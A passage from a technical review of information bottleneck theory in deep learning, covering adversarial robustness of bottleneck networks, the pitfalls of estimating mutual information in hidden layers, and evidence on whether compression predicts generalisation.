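Fischer and Alemi repeated the test on harder images. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 94.4% for the ordinary network and between 93.9% and 95.1% for the bottleneck networks. Under an attack that limits the overall size of the change to an image, accuracy was 66% for the ordinary network and above 80% for the bottleneck networks. On ImageNet, the bottleneck raised a 152-layer network's accuracy by 1.2 points on unaltered images, and from 0.09% to 17.09% under a targeted attack. None of the bottleneck networks had trained on adversarial examples.

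Taken at face value, these results are evidence against the second assumption. Within each experiment, the networks that kept less information about the input were more robust, and moderate compression didn't reduce test accuracy.

### Stronger attacks

A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss to find a harmful change. Gradient obfuscation occurs when the loss is nearly flat or very jagged around an image, so the gradient gives no useful direction and the attack can miss a nearby image that the network misclassifies.

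*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) concluded that earlier results had overstated the networks' robustness because the attacks were too weak. Alexander Alemi, one of its co-authors, had also co-written the 2016 paper and the one with Fischer. In a test on MNIST, a one-step attack could change each pixel by up to half of the brightness range. That is enough to turn every image solid grey, so a strong attack should reduce accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing. The bottleneck networks stayed above 10%, which showed that the attack was missing effective changes. With a smaller limit of 0.2, a 40-step attack reduced their accuracy to zero when it could restart from enough random points.

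On CIFAR-10, Korshunova and colleagues used a group of stronger attacks, which reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks to zero. The accuracy of conditional-bottleneck networks varied greatly with the random starting weights, and the best reached 15.8%. A few were significantly better than the ordinary networks, but Korshunova and colleagues consider the overall evidence of a gain inconclusive.

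Transferred attacks provide a partial check. The attacker builds the altered images on a different network, so obfuscated gradients in the target cannot get in the way. Zhu and colleagues attacked an ordinary convolutional network and a variational bottleneck on MNIST with an iterative attack, both directly and by transfer:

| Attack and largest change per pixel | Ordinary network, accuracy % | Bottleneck network, accuracy % |
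|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| Transferred, 0.15 | 53.7 | 74.3 |
| Transferred, 0.30 | 8.4 | 15.5 |
| Direct, 0.15 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Direct, 0.30 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The bottleneck network did better in every row, so obfuscation is unlikely to explain the whole effect. However, the gain against direct attacks was small. Transferred attacks are usually weaker, so a network that withstands them may still be fragile.

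Later bottleneck methods face the same difficulty. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) reports that its method passes four common checks for obfuscation. But *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes another defence based on random noise that passes the standard checks and still depends on obfuscation. The second paper recommends attacks that average the gradient over many draws of the noise.

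Even a successful bottleneck may not select robust features. In a toy task from Korshunova and colleagues, the first of two input features always has the same sign as the label and ranges up to 10 in size. The second never exceeds 1 in size and has the correct sign only 90% of the time. An ideal bottleneck needs to keep only the sign of the first feature, which is 1 bit. The trained network also relied on the second feature, so an attacker could fool it by shifting that feature by 1. It is unclear whether the bottleneck objective or the training caused this reliance.

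More compression does not always bring more robustness either. Zhai and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, compared several bottleneck methods and found the best robustness at the "knee" of the curve of I(T;Y) against I(X;T), where further compression begins to remove much more information about the label. They also found that methods that add random noise to T are much less robust to attacks than one would expect from how well they compress.

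When the stronger attacks are included, the evidence supports a modest association between compression and robustness over a limited range. This casts doubt on the second assumption, but it is not enough to infer a network's robustness from I(X;T).

### What adversarial training does to information

If compression and robustness are connected, training for robustness might also reduce information. In *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks*, Sperl and Böttinger (2020) trained LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, on adversarial examples for 200 epochs. Every five epochs they computed a score based on the network's activations, and this score fell as attacks became less successful.

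The score uses the entropy formula, −Σ h log h, but applies it to the raw activations h instead of probabilities. An activation of 0.5 contributes 0.35 and an activation of 2 contributes −1.39, whereas no term in a real entropy can be negative. The score therefore depends on the size of the activations, so a drop in the score does not show that I(X;T) fell.

*IB-RAR* combined adversarial training with a bottleneck penalty. On CIFAR-100, with one standard form of adversarial training, the addition raised accuracy under attack from 9.7% to 16.6% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 39.9% to 37.7%. With another form, both accuracies rose. Xu and colleagues replaced mutual information with a measure of statistical dependence that is easier to compute, rewarded dependence on the label, and removed 5% of the feature channels, so the improvement cannot be credited to lower I(X;T) alone.

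Terzi and colleagues describe a result that seems to contradict the idea of compression. One can largely reconstruct an image from an adversarially trained network's representation of it, T, by starting with random pixels and adjusting them until they produce the same T. This works even for images unlike those in the training set, so the robust network has evidently not discarded most of the input.

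Experiments on transfer to new tasks suggest the same. Terzi and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10, froze nearly everything except the final layer, and retrained that layer to classify handwritten digits. The adversarially trained network reached 88.1% accuracy and the standard one 64.2%, so the adversarially trained network's T had apparently kept details irrelevant to the original task. The standard network often did better on closely related tasks. For instance, when the networks were first trained on CIFAR-100, the standard one reached 80.2% on CIFAR-10 and the adversarially trained one 74.5%.

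This supports Amjad and Geiger on exact mutual information, because a network can become robust while T still determines the input almost completely. Terzi and colleagues argue that a different quantity falls, which they call effective information. They imagine adding noise to the trained weights, with more noise where it raises the training loss only slightly, and count only the information about the input that survives in T. This excludes details that are present in T but too faint to survive the noise.

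### The route through Fisher information

The proposed link between effective information and robustness is Fisher information, F, which measures how quickly the distribution of T changes as the input changes. Suppose the input is a single number and T = aX + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Then F = a²/σ². Someone who estimates X from T makes a typical error of σ/a, provided the noise is small. The uncertainty that remains about X is therefore ½ log₂(2πe/F) bits, and

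I(X;T) ≈ h(X) − ½ log₂(2πe/F),

where h(X) is the entropy of the continuous input. If a halves, F falls to a quarter and I(X;T) falls by 1 bit. A small change in the input also moves T only half as far. In this setting, lower information and lower sensitivity are the same thing.

For an image, F is a matrix with one row and one column per pixel. A small change δ to the image changes the distribution of T by a divergence of about ½ δᵀFδ. The worst change of a given size lies along the direction in which F is largest, and adversarial training reduces F in that direction. Training with random noise reduces the average of F over all directions. In the formula for effective information, the determinant of F replaces the single number, so a smaller determinant means less information.

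The later layers cannot undo this robustness. Terzi and colleagues show that a linear classifier reading T can have no more total Fisher information about the input than T itself. Once noise has entered T, rearranging its values can no longer make the predictions more sensitive than T is. This answers Amjad and Geiger's objection for noisy networks, but it requires several assumptions:

- T must contain noise. In a deterministic network the noise is imaginary, and both F and the effective information depend on how much of it one assumes.
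- The perturbation must be small, because F describes only the immediate surroundings of an input.
- The inputs that could have produced a given T must lie close together. An encoder that merges very different photographs of cats violates this condition, although the compression view regards such merging as the ideal.
- Less sensitivity in the worst direction must also mean a smaller determinant. If F is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the determinant is 100. Changing both values to 10 makes the worst-case sensitivity ten times smaller, but the determinant is still 100 and the information has not fallen.
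- T needs at least as many dimensions as the input. With Gaussian noise of fixed size and fewer dimensions than that, the determinant is zero and the formula breaks down. Most classifiers have far fewer dimensions in their last layers than their images have pixels.

F is also computed without the label. If a network becomes less sensitive to details that distinguish cats from dogs, both F and I(X;T) will fall while its accuracy gets worse.

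Compression and robustness might therefore rise together by this route without either being a measure of the other. Among networks that have the same architecture and noise level and all classify well, lower I(X;T) could be useful evidence of robustness. The modest correlations that Galloway and colleagues found in infinitely wide networks fit this account. In other cases it may be better to target sensitivity directly. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), a review, describes a method that adds a separate penalty on Fisher information to the bottleneck objective. This penalty would be unnecessary if lower I(X;T) always brought lower sensitivity.

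## What estimates of mutual information measure

Experiments on compression produce finite estimates of I(X;T) that rise and fall during training, although the true value in an ordinary deterministic network is usually infinite or constant. The published curves therefore depend on how researchers made the estimates finite, and a fall often means only that activations have moved closer together.

### Why the true value is infinite or constant

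Suppose T is a single number, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each of its decimal digits adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. A real number has infinitely many digits, and in a deterministic network the input X determines all of them, so T carries infinitely many bits about X.

Amjad and Geiger's proof covers activation functions that are never flat, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and leaky ReLU, which has a gentle slope for negative inputs. Ordinary ReLU is flat for those inputs, so for some weights T takes only a few separate values and the information is finite. Digital photographs are not strictly continuous, but this makes little practical difference because a 32 × 32-pixel colour image with 256 levels per colour can hold up to 24,576 bits.

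On a finite dataset, the mutual information between the input and a layer can be at most the logarithm of the number of examples, or 12 bits for the 4,096 inputs of the 2017 experiment by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby. A tanh layer almost always reaches this limit, because it loses information only if two inputs produce exactly the same activations in every unit, and randomly chosen weights have zero probability of causing that. Even a layer with three units can keep all 12 bits, because inputs with similar activations can still differ in the later decimal places.

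Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby nevertheless plotted values that fell over thousands of epochs. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) explains that finite values in an information plane generally require an extra choice, such as sorting activations into bins or adding noise. The 2017 experiment used 30 bins per unit.

### Binning one neuron

*On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* uses a single neuron to show how binning can produce compression. The input X is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The neuron multiplies X by a weight w and applies an activation function. The mutual information between X and the binned activation equals the entropy of the binned activation, which can be calculated from the probability of each bin.

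The table shows this calculation for four weights. It uses 30 bins between −1 and 1 for the tanh neuron, and bins of the same width for the ReLU neuron, continuing upwards as far as needed.

| Weight w | Binned information, tanh, bits | Binned information, ReLU, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.64 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 4.88 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 2.04 | 5.11 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 6.80 |

The true mutual information is infinite in all eight cases. With a weight of 0.1, the tanh activations stay close to zero and occupy only a few bins. With a weight of 1, they spread almost evenly over all 30 bins, and the estimate comes close to its maximum of log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits. Larger weights push most activations towards −1 or 1, which is called saturation. At a weight of 10, about 87% of them are in the two end bins. At 100, about 99% are, split almost evenly between the two, so the estimate falls to about 1 bit.

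ReLU sets the negative half of the inputs to zero. Its output has no upper limit, so the other half spreads over more bins as the weight grows, and the estimate keeps rising. Networks usually start with small weights that grow during training, so a tanh network's estimate should rise and then fall, while a ReLU network's should only rise.

Saxe and colleagues found the same pattern in full networks. Using the original code, they reproduced the 2017 result with tanh. When they switched to ReLU, with 100 bins covering the range up to the largest activation in the whole training run, the estimate rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, using an estimator that adds Gaussian noise instead of binning. The tanh networks also compressed when every update used the full training set, so compression did not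 require the randomness of small batches.

### The reply from adaptive estimators

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied in the online review discussion that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. The critics tried two more estimators and still found no compression phase.

*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) makes the most detailed case against the critics' binning. In a ReLU network, the largest activation can differ by a factor of 100 between layers and epochs. If the largest activation of the run is 100 and there are 100 bins, each bin has a width of 1. If a layer's activations all stay below 1, they fall into the lowest bin, and the layer's estimated information is zero however they vary within that range.

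Chelombiev and colleagues therefore chose new bins for every layer at every epoch, so that each bin contained the same number of distinct activation values. For estimates based on added noise, they adjusted the noise to the layer's largest activation. They applied both methods to the 2017 task, with 50 random initialisations for each activation function.

ReLU networks compressed from some starting weights but not from others. In some runs, compression came before fitting, in others there was only fitting, and in others the hidden layers hardly moved. These differences cancelled out, so the average over 50 networks had no distinct phases. Networks with three other activation functions that don't saturate at both ends (ELU, Swish and centred softplus) compressed on average, though less than tanh networks. Weight decay caused strong compression in ReLU networks.

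These results refute the claim that compression in the information plane requires saturation at both ends, but they don't show that the original theory is correct. In the experiments by Chelombiev and colleagues, even the order of the phases depended on the starting weights. Geiger points out that the adaptive bins also make the results harder to interpret, because they are narrower where activations accumulate. For the single tanh neuron in the table, 30 such bins would give an estimate of 4.9 bits at any weight, as long as all the activations were different. A falling estimate must therefore come from exact repeats or from changes in how the activations are arranged across units.

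### Compression as clustering

To study compression in networks where I(X;T) is finite, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit (*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). The noise was part of the network during and after training, so the information in T was a real property of the network. Small amounts of noise reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. A convolutional network misclassified about 50 of 10,000 MNIST images both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05, compared with 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5.

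Goldfeld and colleagues first trained a single tanh neuron on four inputs, with −3, −1 and 1 in one class and 3 in the other. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01. The weight began at zero, so all four outputs were the same and T carried no information about the input. As the weight grew, the outputs moved apart, and with four clearly separate outputs the information would be 2 bits. Further growth pushed the three outputs of the first class together near one end of the tanh range, and the information fell when they became too close to distinguish through the noise. If those three outputs merge completely, the information is 0.81 bits, the entropy of a variable with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4.

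With more noise, the three outputs were indistinguishable from the start, so the information only rose, as the two classes separated. The same clustering can therefore appear as compression at one noise level but not at another.

In the larger network from the 2017 task, the information in a three-unit layer rose until about epoch 28, as the representations spread out. They began to cluster from about epoch 80, and the information fell. Goldfeld and colleagues then repeated the training with a constraint that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which limits how far a layer can stretch its inputs. Most units did not saturate, no tight clusters formed and the compression disappeared. A network with linear activations, which cannot saturate, also showed compression when its representations formed clusters. Compression therefore accompanied clustering whether or not units could saturate,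 which is good evidence that clustering causes it.

The entropy of the binned activations differed from the noisy information, so it is "formally not an estimator" of the mutual information. But the binned entropy and the noisy information rose and fell together, which suggests that earlier binning experiments had tracked the clustering of activations.

In wide layers, binning can fail to detect even the clustering of examples from the same class. Goldfeld and colleagues gave each unit of an MNIST network only two bins, one for negative and one for positive activations. Even with so few bins, the estimate for every layer stayed at about 13.3 bits throughout training, the maximum for 10,000 images. A layer with 128 units has 2¹²⁸ possible patterns, so almost every image had its own pattern. Yet examples of the same class had moved closer together in the later layers, and in one layer the binned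 entropy of most individual units had fallen.

Computing the noisy information directly is also computationally demanding. In theory, guaranteeing an error of about 0.8 natural units (1.2 bits) in the small network required 4 billion samples, though in practice the estimate was stable with 4 million. The number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Geiger's conclusion about information planes

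After reviewing 20 studies, Geiger concludes that compression in an information plane is often compatible with geometric compression, either because the representations cluster or because they all shrink. One illustration has 512 examples in four equally common classes:

| Width of the bins | Estimated I(X;T), bits |
|---|---|
| Small enough to separate all the examples | 9 |
| One bin for each class cluster | 2 |
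| Large enough to hold all the examples | 0 |

The representation is the same in every row. As with added noise, shrinking all the activations would have the same effect as widening the bins.

Estimates based on Gaussian noise are geometric too. One common method gives an upper limit on the noisy information for N examples:

−(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ [(1/N) Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σ²)].

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the representations of examples i and j, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If all the representations coincide, every exponential is 1 and the result is zero. If they are all far apart compared with σ, only the terms with i = j contribute and the result is log₂ N. The formula depends only on the distances, the number of examples and the chosen noise.

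Two information planes from different estimators can therefore disagree without either being wrong. The estimates may also show patterns that are impossible for true mutual information. In one study that Geiger reviews, a layer with two units appeared to hold less information about the input than the next layer, which had twelve. A layer cannot hold more information about the input than the layer before it, but its estimate can be higher because a wider layer has more possible bin patterns.

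The conclusion does not apply to every network, so some of the evidence for information-theoretic compression may still be sound. A fall in I(X;T) can be a real loss of information when activations take only a few discrete values or when noise is part of the network.

### What this means for the robustness argument

Amjad and Geiger's objection relies on the fact that one-to-one maps of T leave mutual information unchanged, but such maps can change an estimate that uses fixed bins. A map that draws a class together can put more of its members into the same bin, and one that spreads the class out can put them into different bins. A binned estimate may therefore respond to changes in distance, and so to robustness, even in a deterministic network where the true mutual information cannot.

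The estimate also responds to changes that don't affect robustness. Suppose a ReLU neuron's incoming weight increases from 1 to 10 while its outgoing weight falls to a tenth of its value. The network still computes the same function, so its robustness, test accuracy and generalisation gap are unchanged. But the binned estimate rises from 3.33 to 5.11 bits, according to the table for a single neuron. Saxe and colleagues describe linear networks that likewise generalise identically but have different estimated information. Scaling the bins to the activations removes this effect, but also hides any real shrinkage of the activations relative to noise of a fixed size.

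The estimate also depends on where the bins lie. If a boundary lies at zero, activations of −0.01 and 0.01 count as different, while 0.01 and 0.06 may count as equal. The labels do not affect binned I(X;T). In the earlier example of four inputs on a line, the arrangements AABB and ABAB receive the same value with any bins, although AABB has a much wider margin.

Amjad and Geiger consider quantised (binned) versions of the bottleneck objective, but point out that these give large groups of networks the same value and do not necessarily separate robust networks from fragile ones. They think adding noise is more promising because it can favour robust representations.

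In a deterministic network, any correlation between a binned estimate of mutual information and the generalisation gap is evidence about the geometry of the hidden representation T under a particular choice of bins, not about how much information the network has discarded.

### Exact information in quantised networks

Researchers can avoid the estimation problem by making the network discrete. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, rounded every activation to one of 256 levels (8 bits) before passing it to the next layer. They trained the network with this rounding in place, so later layers never received the finer detail. On the 2017 task, they could calculate I(X;T) exactly by going through all 4,096 inputs. They averaged the results over 50 networks of each type.

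With tanh activations, the output layer and the last hidden layer compressed, while information in the earlier layers was high and almost constant. With ReLU activations, only the output layer compressed. Binning after training therefore did not cause the compression in the last hidden tanh layer or its absence from the hidden ReLU layers. But the 2017 study had found compression in every layer, and for the earlier layers this seems to have depended on the coarse bins.

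Lorenzen and colleagues also varied the number of bins for networks without quantisation. They reproduced the original tanh result with 30 bins and the original ReLU result with 100. When they used only 30 bins for ReLU, the estimated information about the label sometimes increased from one layer to the next, which is impossible for the true values.

The amount of real compression depends on the network's precision. Three units with 256 levels each can form about 16.8 million patterns, many more than the 4,096 inputs. With 16 levels each, they can form exactly 4,096. Networks with 16 levels lost more information between layers but fitted the data less well. At ordinary 32-bit precision, networks lost almost no information.

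For MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues used a ReLU network that narrowed to two units. It had small compression phases after about 1,500 epochs but reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but the information stayed at its maximum except in the last layer, even with 8-bit activations, so the exact method was uninformative for these networks.

The robustness objection also returns when mutual information is computed exactly. Replacing the activation patterns of a quantised layer one-to-one with new patterns leaves I(X;T) unchanged, even if the new patterns for cats and dogs are much closer together.

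### How many examples an estimate needs

Binary networks, whose hidden units output only 0 or 1, are an extreme case of quantisation. Nothnagel and Geiger estimate mutual information in these networks by counting how often each activation pattern occurs and putting the frequencies into the entropy formula. This requires no bins, but it does require enough examples to estimate the frequencies, and a layer with D binary units has 2ᴰ possible patterns.

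This estimator was tested on artificial data with a known entropy, using 1,000 samples of up to 20 independent random bits. The estimate began to fall below the true value at about seven or eight bits. As the number of bits increased, it levelled off at log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. At that point almost every sample has its own pattern, so the estimate depends only on the number of samples. If the 20 bits are fair coin flips, the true entropy is 20 bits, about twice the estimate.

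An estimate from N examples cannot exceed log₂ N bits. Nothnagel and Geiger consider about 800 examples enough for a layer of seven binary neurons and 10,000 for a layer of ten. For D binary neurons, a standard approximation puts the average shortfall at up to (2ᴰ − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits when all the patterns occur reasonably often. This gives about 0.11 bits for seven neurons and 0.07 for ten, so the error is small at the recommended sample sizes.

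Most layers in practical networks are much wider than this. With 10,000 examples, the estimate for 20 binary neurons cannot exceed 13.3 bits, although the true value can be as high as 20. If training reduced the information from 20 bits to 13.3, the estimate might stay flat, and a user would conclude that no compression had occurred. The estimate becomes reliable again if the layer ends up producing few enough distinct patterns. In one network trained on MNIST, the estimate ended slightly above 3.3 bits, which corresponds to roughly one pattern per digit.

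The starting value of I(X;T) also depends on the type of network. In the binary networks that Nothnagel and Geiger examine most closely, I(X;T) was highest at the first epoch, whereas binned estimates for networks with continuous activations usually rise first. Their explanation is that small random weights produce varied patterns of zeros and ones in a binary network, but in a continuous one they produce activations close to zero, which fall into only a few bins. The initial rise in many information planes may therefore reflect growing activations rather than a network learning more about its input.

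### Finite information through dropout

Noise can make mutual information finite without restricting the network to a few activation levels. Adilova and colleagues prove this for continuous dropout, which multiplies each activation by a random factor, typically drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 1. For a single unit, T = f(X)D, where f(X) is the activation before the noise and D is the random factor. Given the input, the spread of T is proportional to the size of f(X), so

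I(X;T) = h(T) − E[log₂ |f(X)|] − h(D).

Here h is the entropy of a continuous variable, as before, and E is the average over inputs. Inputs for which f(X) is close to zero could make the information infinite, because the noise almost vanishes there and T becomes extremely precise. The proof has to show that the average of log₂ |f(X)| is still finite.

This depends on how quickly f approaches zero. Suppose X is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If f(x) = x, the average of log₂ f is −1.44, and if f(x) = x³, it is −4.33. Both are finite, but if f(x) = exp(−1/x), the logarithm is proportional to −1/x and its average is minus infinity.

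The theorem covers networks with analytic activation functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid. An earlier proof covered ReLU. An analytic function equals a power series around every point, which rules out behaviour like that of exp(−1/x) near zero. Adilova and colleagues show that the network's output is at least as large as some power of the distance to its nearest zero, so the average of the logarithm is finite. They also assume that the inputs have a bounded probability density and lie in a bounded region.

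Ordinary dropout, which either switches a unit off or leaves it on, does not meet the theorem's conditions because when all the units happen to stay on, the layer passes on its exact activations with unlimited precision.

Continuous dropout also solves the scaling problem of fixed bins. If all the activations double, the noise doubles with them, and I(X;T) stays the same. But the theorem doesn't give the value of I(X;T), so researchers still have to estimate it. For dropout networks, Adilova and colleagues estimate the entropy of T and subtract an estimate of its entropy given the input, so errors in either estimate affect the result.

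They also warn against treating low information as proof of clustering. In their toy model, each class has a centre, the encoder scatters examples around it, and noise then blurs their positions. If both the scatter and the noise are Gaussian, with standard deviations s and σ, the information that T adds about the input beyond the label is

½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²) bits

per dimension. With s and σ both equal to 1, this is 0.5 bits. With both equal to 0.1, it is also 0.5 bits, although the clusters are ten times tighter. Low information can therefore come from tight clusters or from strong noise. Among about 500 trained networks, the relationship between information and clustering was not linear, and in some training setups it reversed. The link that Goldfeld and colleagues found under fixed noise does not carry over automatically to other kinds of noise.

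### Recoverability as a substitute

Another option is to measure how well the input can be reconstructed, without treating the result as mutual information. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* does this for convolutional networks, where a layer applies the same filters to each small patch of its input. It trains a decoder to reconstruct each patch from the layer's output and tests it on patches from other images. Recoverability is R², the share of the variance in the patches that the decoder reproduces. If the patches have a variance of 10 and the reconstruction errors a variance of 3, recoverability is 0.7.

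Doubling all the activations does not change recoverability, because the main decoder is linear and can halve its weights. But recoverability, unlike mutual information, depends on the form in which a layer stores the input. If a layer scrambles the input in a complicated but reversible way, it keeps all the information, but a linear decoder may recover very little. Recoverability also gives more weight to the parts of the input that vary most. In simple cases where the true information is known, recoverability had a rank correlation of 0.97 with it using the best possible decoder, and a weaker correlation using a restricted one.

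The method is practical for large networks because the decoder's size depends on the size of the patch, not the whole image. But it measures how much information a layer keeps about its own input, which may already lack much of the information in the original image. Adding up the information lost at each layer would not give I(X;T).

The paper applied the method to nine networks already trained on ImageNet. In seven of them, recoverability fell from close to 1.0 in the first layer with patches larger than one pixel to 0.4 or less in the last such layer. A comparison with random weights showed that learning alone did not explain this fall, because trained weights made the input easier to recover in some cases and harder in others. The strongest overall predictor of recoverability was the number of dimensions of variation a layer had to fit into its output channels.

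## Whether compressed networks generalise better

An estimate of I(X;T) could be useful, whatever it measures, if networks with lower values generalise better. To test this, researchers train many networks and compare their compression at the end of training with either test accuracy or the generalisation gap. The result depends a good deal on which they choose.

### Compression in the last layer

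Chelombiev and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2019, using accuracy as the outcome. They scored each layer by the fraction of its peak information that it had lost by the end of training, then averaged these scores to get a score for the network. For example, a layer whose estimated information peaks at 10 bits and ends at 6 scores 0.4.

Among ReLU networks that differed only in their random starting weights, compression in the hidden layers had no significant correlation with accuracy. Averages over 50 networks for each activation function also showed no significant correlation. Only compression in the output layer correlated with higher accuracy. The compression score measures how far a layer's information fell rather than its final level, so a layer that stays at 4 bits throughout scores 0, while one that drops from 8 bits to 4 scores 0.5.

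Geiger finds the output-layer result plausible because that layer represents the network's confidence. A network that is unsure whether pictures show cats or dogs gives them many different probabilities, which fall into many bins. A confident network gives nearly every picture a probability close to 0 or 1, so nearly all the outputs fall into two bins and the mutual information is about 1 bit. Confidence usually grows with accuracy, but a confidently wrong network would compress just as much. Researchers can also read confidence from the outputs without estimating mutual information.

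The weight decay that made the hidden layers compress strongly in these experiments also prevented overfitting, so test accuracy kept rising throughout training. Chelombiev and colleagues suggest that networks may avoid overfitting by compressing. It is equally possible that weight decay causes compression and prevents overfitting independently.

Geiger concludes in a review that the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation is more convincing than the evidence for one. In one counterexample, from Saxe and colleagues, a tanh network compressed even though it had strongly overfitted.

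### Networks that discard nothing

In some networks with wide or convolutional layers, the estimate of I(X;T) stays at its maximum throughout training. Such networks have reached state-of-the-art accuracy, so Geiger concludes that compression in the information plane is not necessary for good generalisation.

These estimates alone would be weak evidence, since binning can miss compression in wide layers. Networks that are invertible by design avoid this problem because they cannot compress. One common design splits a layer's input into two halves, a and b, and outputs a and b + f(a). The function f can be any function the network learns, and subtracting f(a) recovers b. For example, if a is 3, b is 5 and f squares its input, the layer outputs 3 and 14, and 14 − 9 gives back 5. The next layer swaps the roles of the halves. T still determines the input exactly after any number of these layers,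 so I(X;T) stays at its maximum whatever the weights are. Geiger cites two studies of invertible networks as agreeing with the conclusion that compression is unnecessary.

Invertible networks can classify new examples well even though their hidden layers discard no information, so hidden layers don't have to compress for a network to generalise. An invertible network does compress when it outputs a class, but so does every classifier, however badly it generalises. The success of invertible networks doesn't settle whether, among networks that compress to different degrees, those that compress more generalise better.

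### 375 binary networks

Binary networks suit this question well because their I(X;T) is finite. Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 of them for 3,000 epochs each, in 125 experiments of three runs. The experiments used MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and the 2017 task of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby.

Only the units in the fully connected hidden layers were binary, and the weights remained ordinary numbers. A unit's jump from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so training used a substitute that passed the gradient through the jump unchanged if the unit's input lay between −1 and 1, and blocked it otherwise.

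The compression factor is the drop in I(X;T) from its highest value in the run to its average over the last 50 epochs, divided by the highest value. A layer that peaks at 8 bits and ends at 5 has a compression factor of 37.5%. The factor was at least 25% in a large majority of the weight-decay experiments. Stronger weight decay increased it on the 2017 task and CIFAR-10, but less clearly on the other two datasets. Earlier layers seemed to compress more than later ones.

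Different training runs can have the same factor. On MNIST, a large fully connected network compressed within the first hundred epochs and reached a validation accuracy of 96.8%. On FashionMNIST, the last hidden layer of a small network compressed and then regained information until it held about as much as the layer before it, at which point it was only relabelling that layer's patterns. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 lost information about the input early in training, faster than it gained information about the label, and reached a validation accuracy of only 53.3%.

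Nothnagel and Geiger compared compression with generalisation by correlating the final value of I(X;T) with validation accuracy. They did not use the compression factor or the generalisation gap in this comparison. The table gives Spearman's correlation for the last hidden layer. A positive value means that the more compressed networks were less accurate.

| Network | 2017 task | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
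|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, layers of 10, 8, 6 and 4 units | 0.55 | – | – | – |
| Small, layers of 50, 10 and 10 | – | 0.38 | 0.77 | – |
| Large, layers of 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 | – | −0.76 | −0.36 | – |
| Large, with one narrow layer | – | 0.68 | 0.86 | – |
| Hourglass: narrow layer, then wider ones | – | 0.78 | 0.60 | – |
| LeNet-5 (convolutional) | – | −0.57 | −0.29 | −0.64 |
| LeNet-5 with smaller final layers | – | – | – | −0.26 |
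| LeNet-5 with final layers of varying width | – | – | – | 0.49 |

All the values except −0.29 and −0.26 are statistically significant. Compressed networks were therefore more accurate in some groups and less accurate in others, and both effects were often large.

The architecture seems to matter more than the images. For all five architectures trained on both MNIST and FashionMNIST, the correlation has the same sign on both datasets. It is negative for the large fully connected network and the standard LeNet-5, meaning that compression went with higher accuracy, and positive for the small networks.

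Correlations are also positive wherever the width of a layer varied, and this is almost inevitable for the narrow-layer and hourglass networks. The narrow layer had between 2 and 10 units. Two binary units have only four patterns, so the layers after them can hold at most 2 bits and predict at most four of the ten classes, which limits accuracy to about 40%. Widening the layer allows both more information and higher accuracy. These correlations show that a network can be too narrow for its task, but they provide little evidence against moderate compression.

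### Three patterns under weight decay

In the other groups, the architecture stayed fixed and the strength of weight decay varied from 0 to 2. Nothnagel and Geiger plot three cases in detail.

For the small network on FashionMNIST, I(X;T) and accuracy both rose as weight decay increased, then both fell beyond a certain strength. Their correlation was therefore strongly positive, at 0.77.

In the large network on MNIST, stronger weight decay raised I(X;T) and lowered accuracy. The correlation between I(X;T) and accuracy was −0.76, so in this case the more compressed networks tended to be more accurate.

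Nothnagel and Geiger treat the LeNet-5 with smaller final layers, trained on CIFAR-10, as the typical case. Accuracy rose and then fell as weight decay increased, which they interpret as a change from overfitting to a good fit and then to underfitting. They write in the main text that I(X;T) fell throughout, but in the figure caption that it rose. Either way, I(X;T) correlated only weakly with accuracy overall, because it moved in one direction while accuracy rose and then fell.

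If I(X;T) did fall throughout as weight decay increased, the sign of its correlation with accuracy depends on which strengths of weight decay a study includes. Compression appears to help over the weaker half of the range, where accuracy rises as I(X;T) falls, but appears to do harm over the stronger half, where both fall. Two careful studies of the same architecture and dataset could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they used different strengths of weight decay.

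### Tight clusters as a measure of compression

Geometric compression, the tight clustering of representations, might be a better guide to generalisation than I(X;T). Researchers often study it through neural collapse, which tends to occur when training continues after a classifier has fitted its training set. The representations of each class shrink towards a single point, and these points end up equally far apart.

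There are theoretical reasons to expect collapse to improve generalisation. According to *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025), the variance of representations within a class limits both the generalisation error and the amount of redundant information that T keeps. *Towards understanding neural collapse in supervised contrastive learning with the information bottleneck* (2023) likewise proposes that collapse compresses representations while improving generalisation, and reports supporting experiments. Its argument requires the training labels to be informative enough to predict the test labels, so it would not apply to a network that collapses around random labels.

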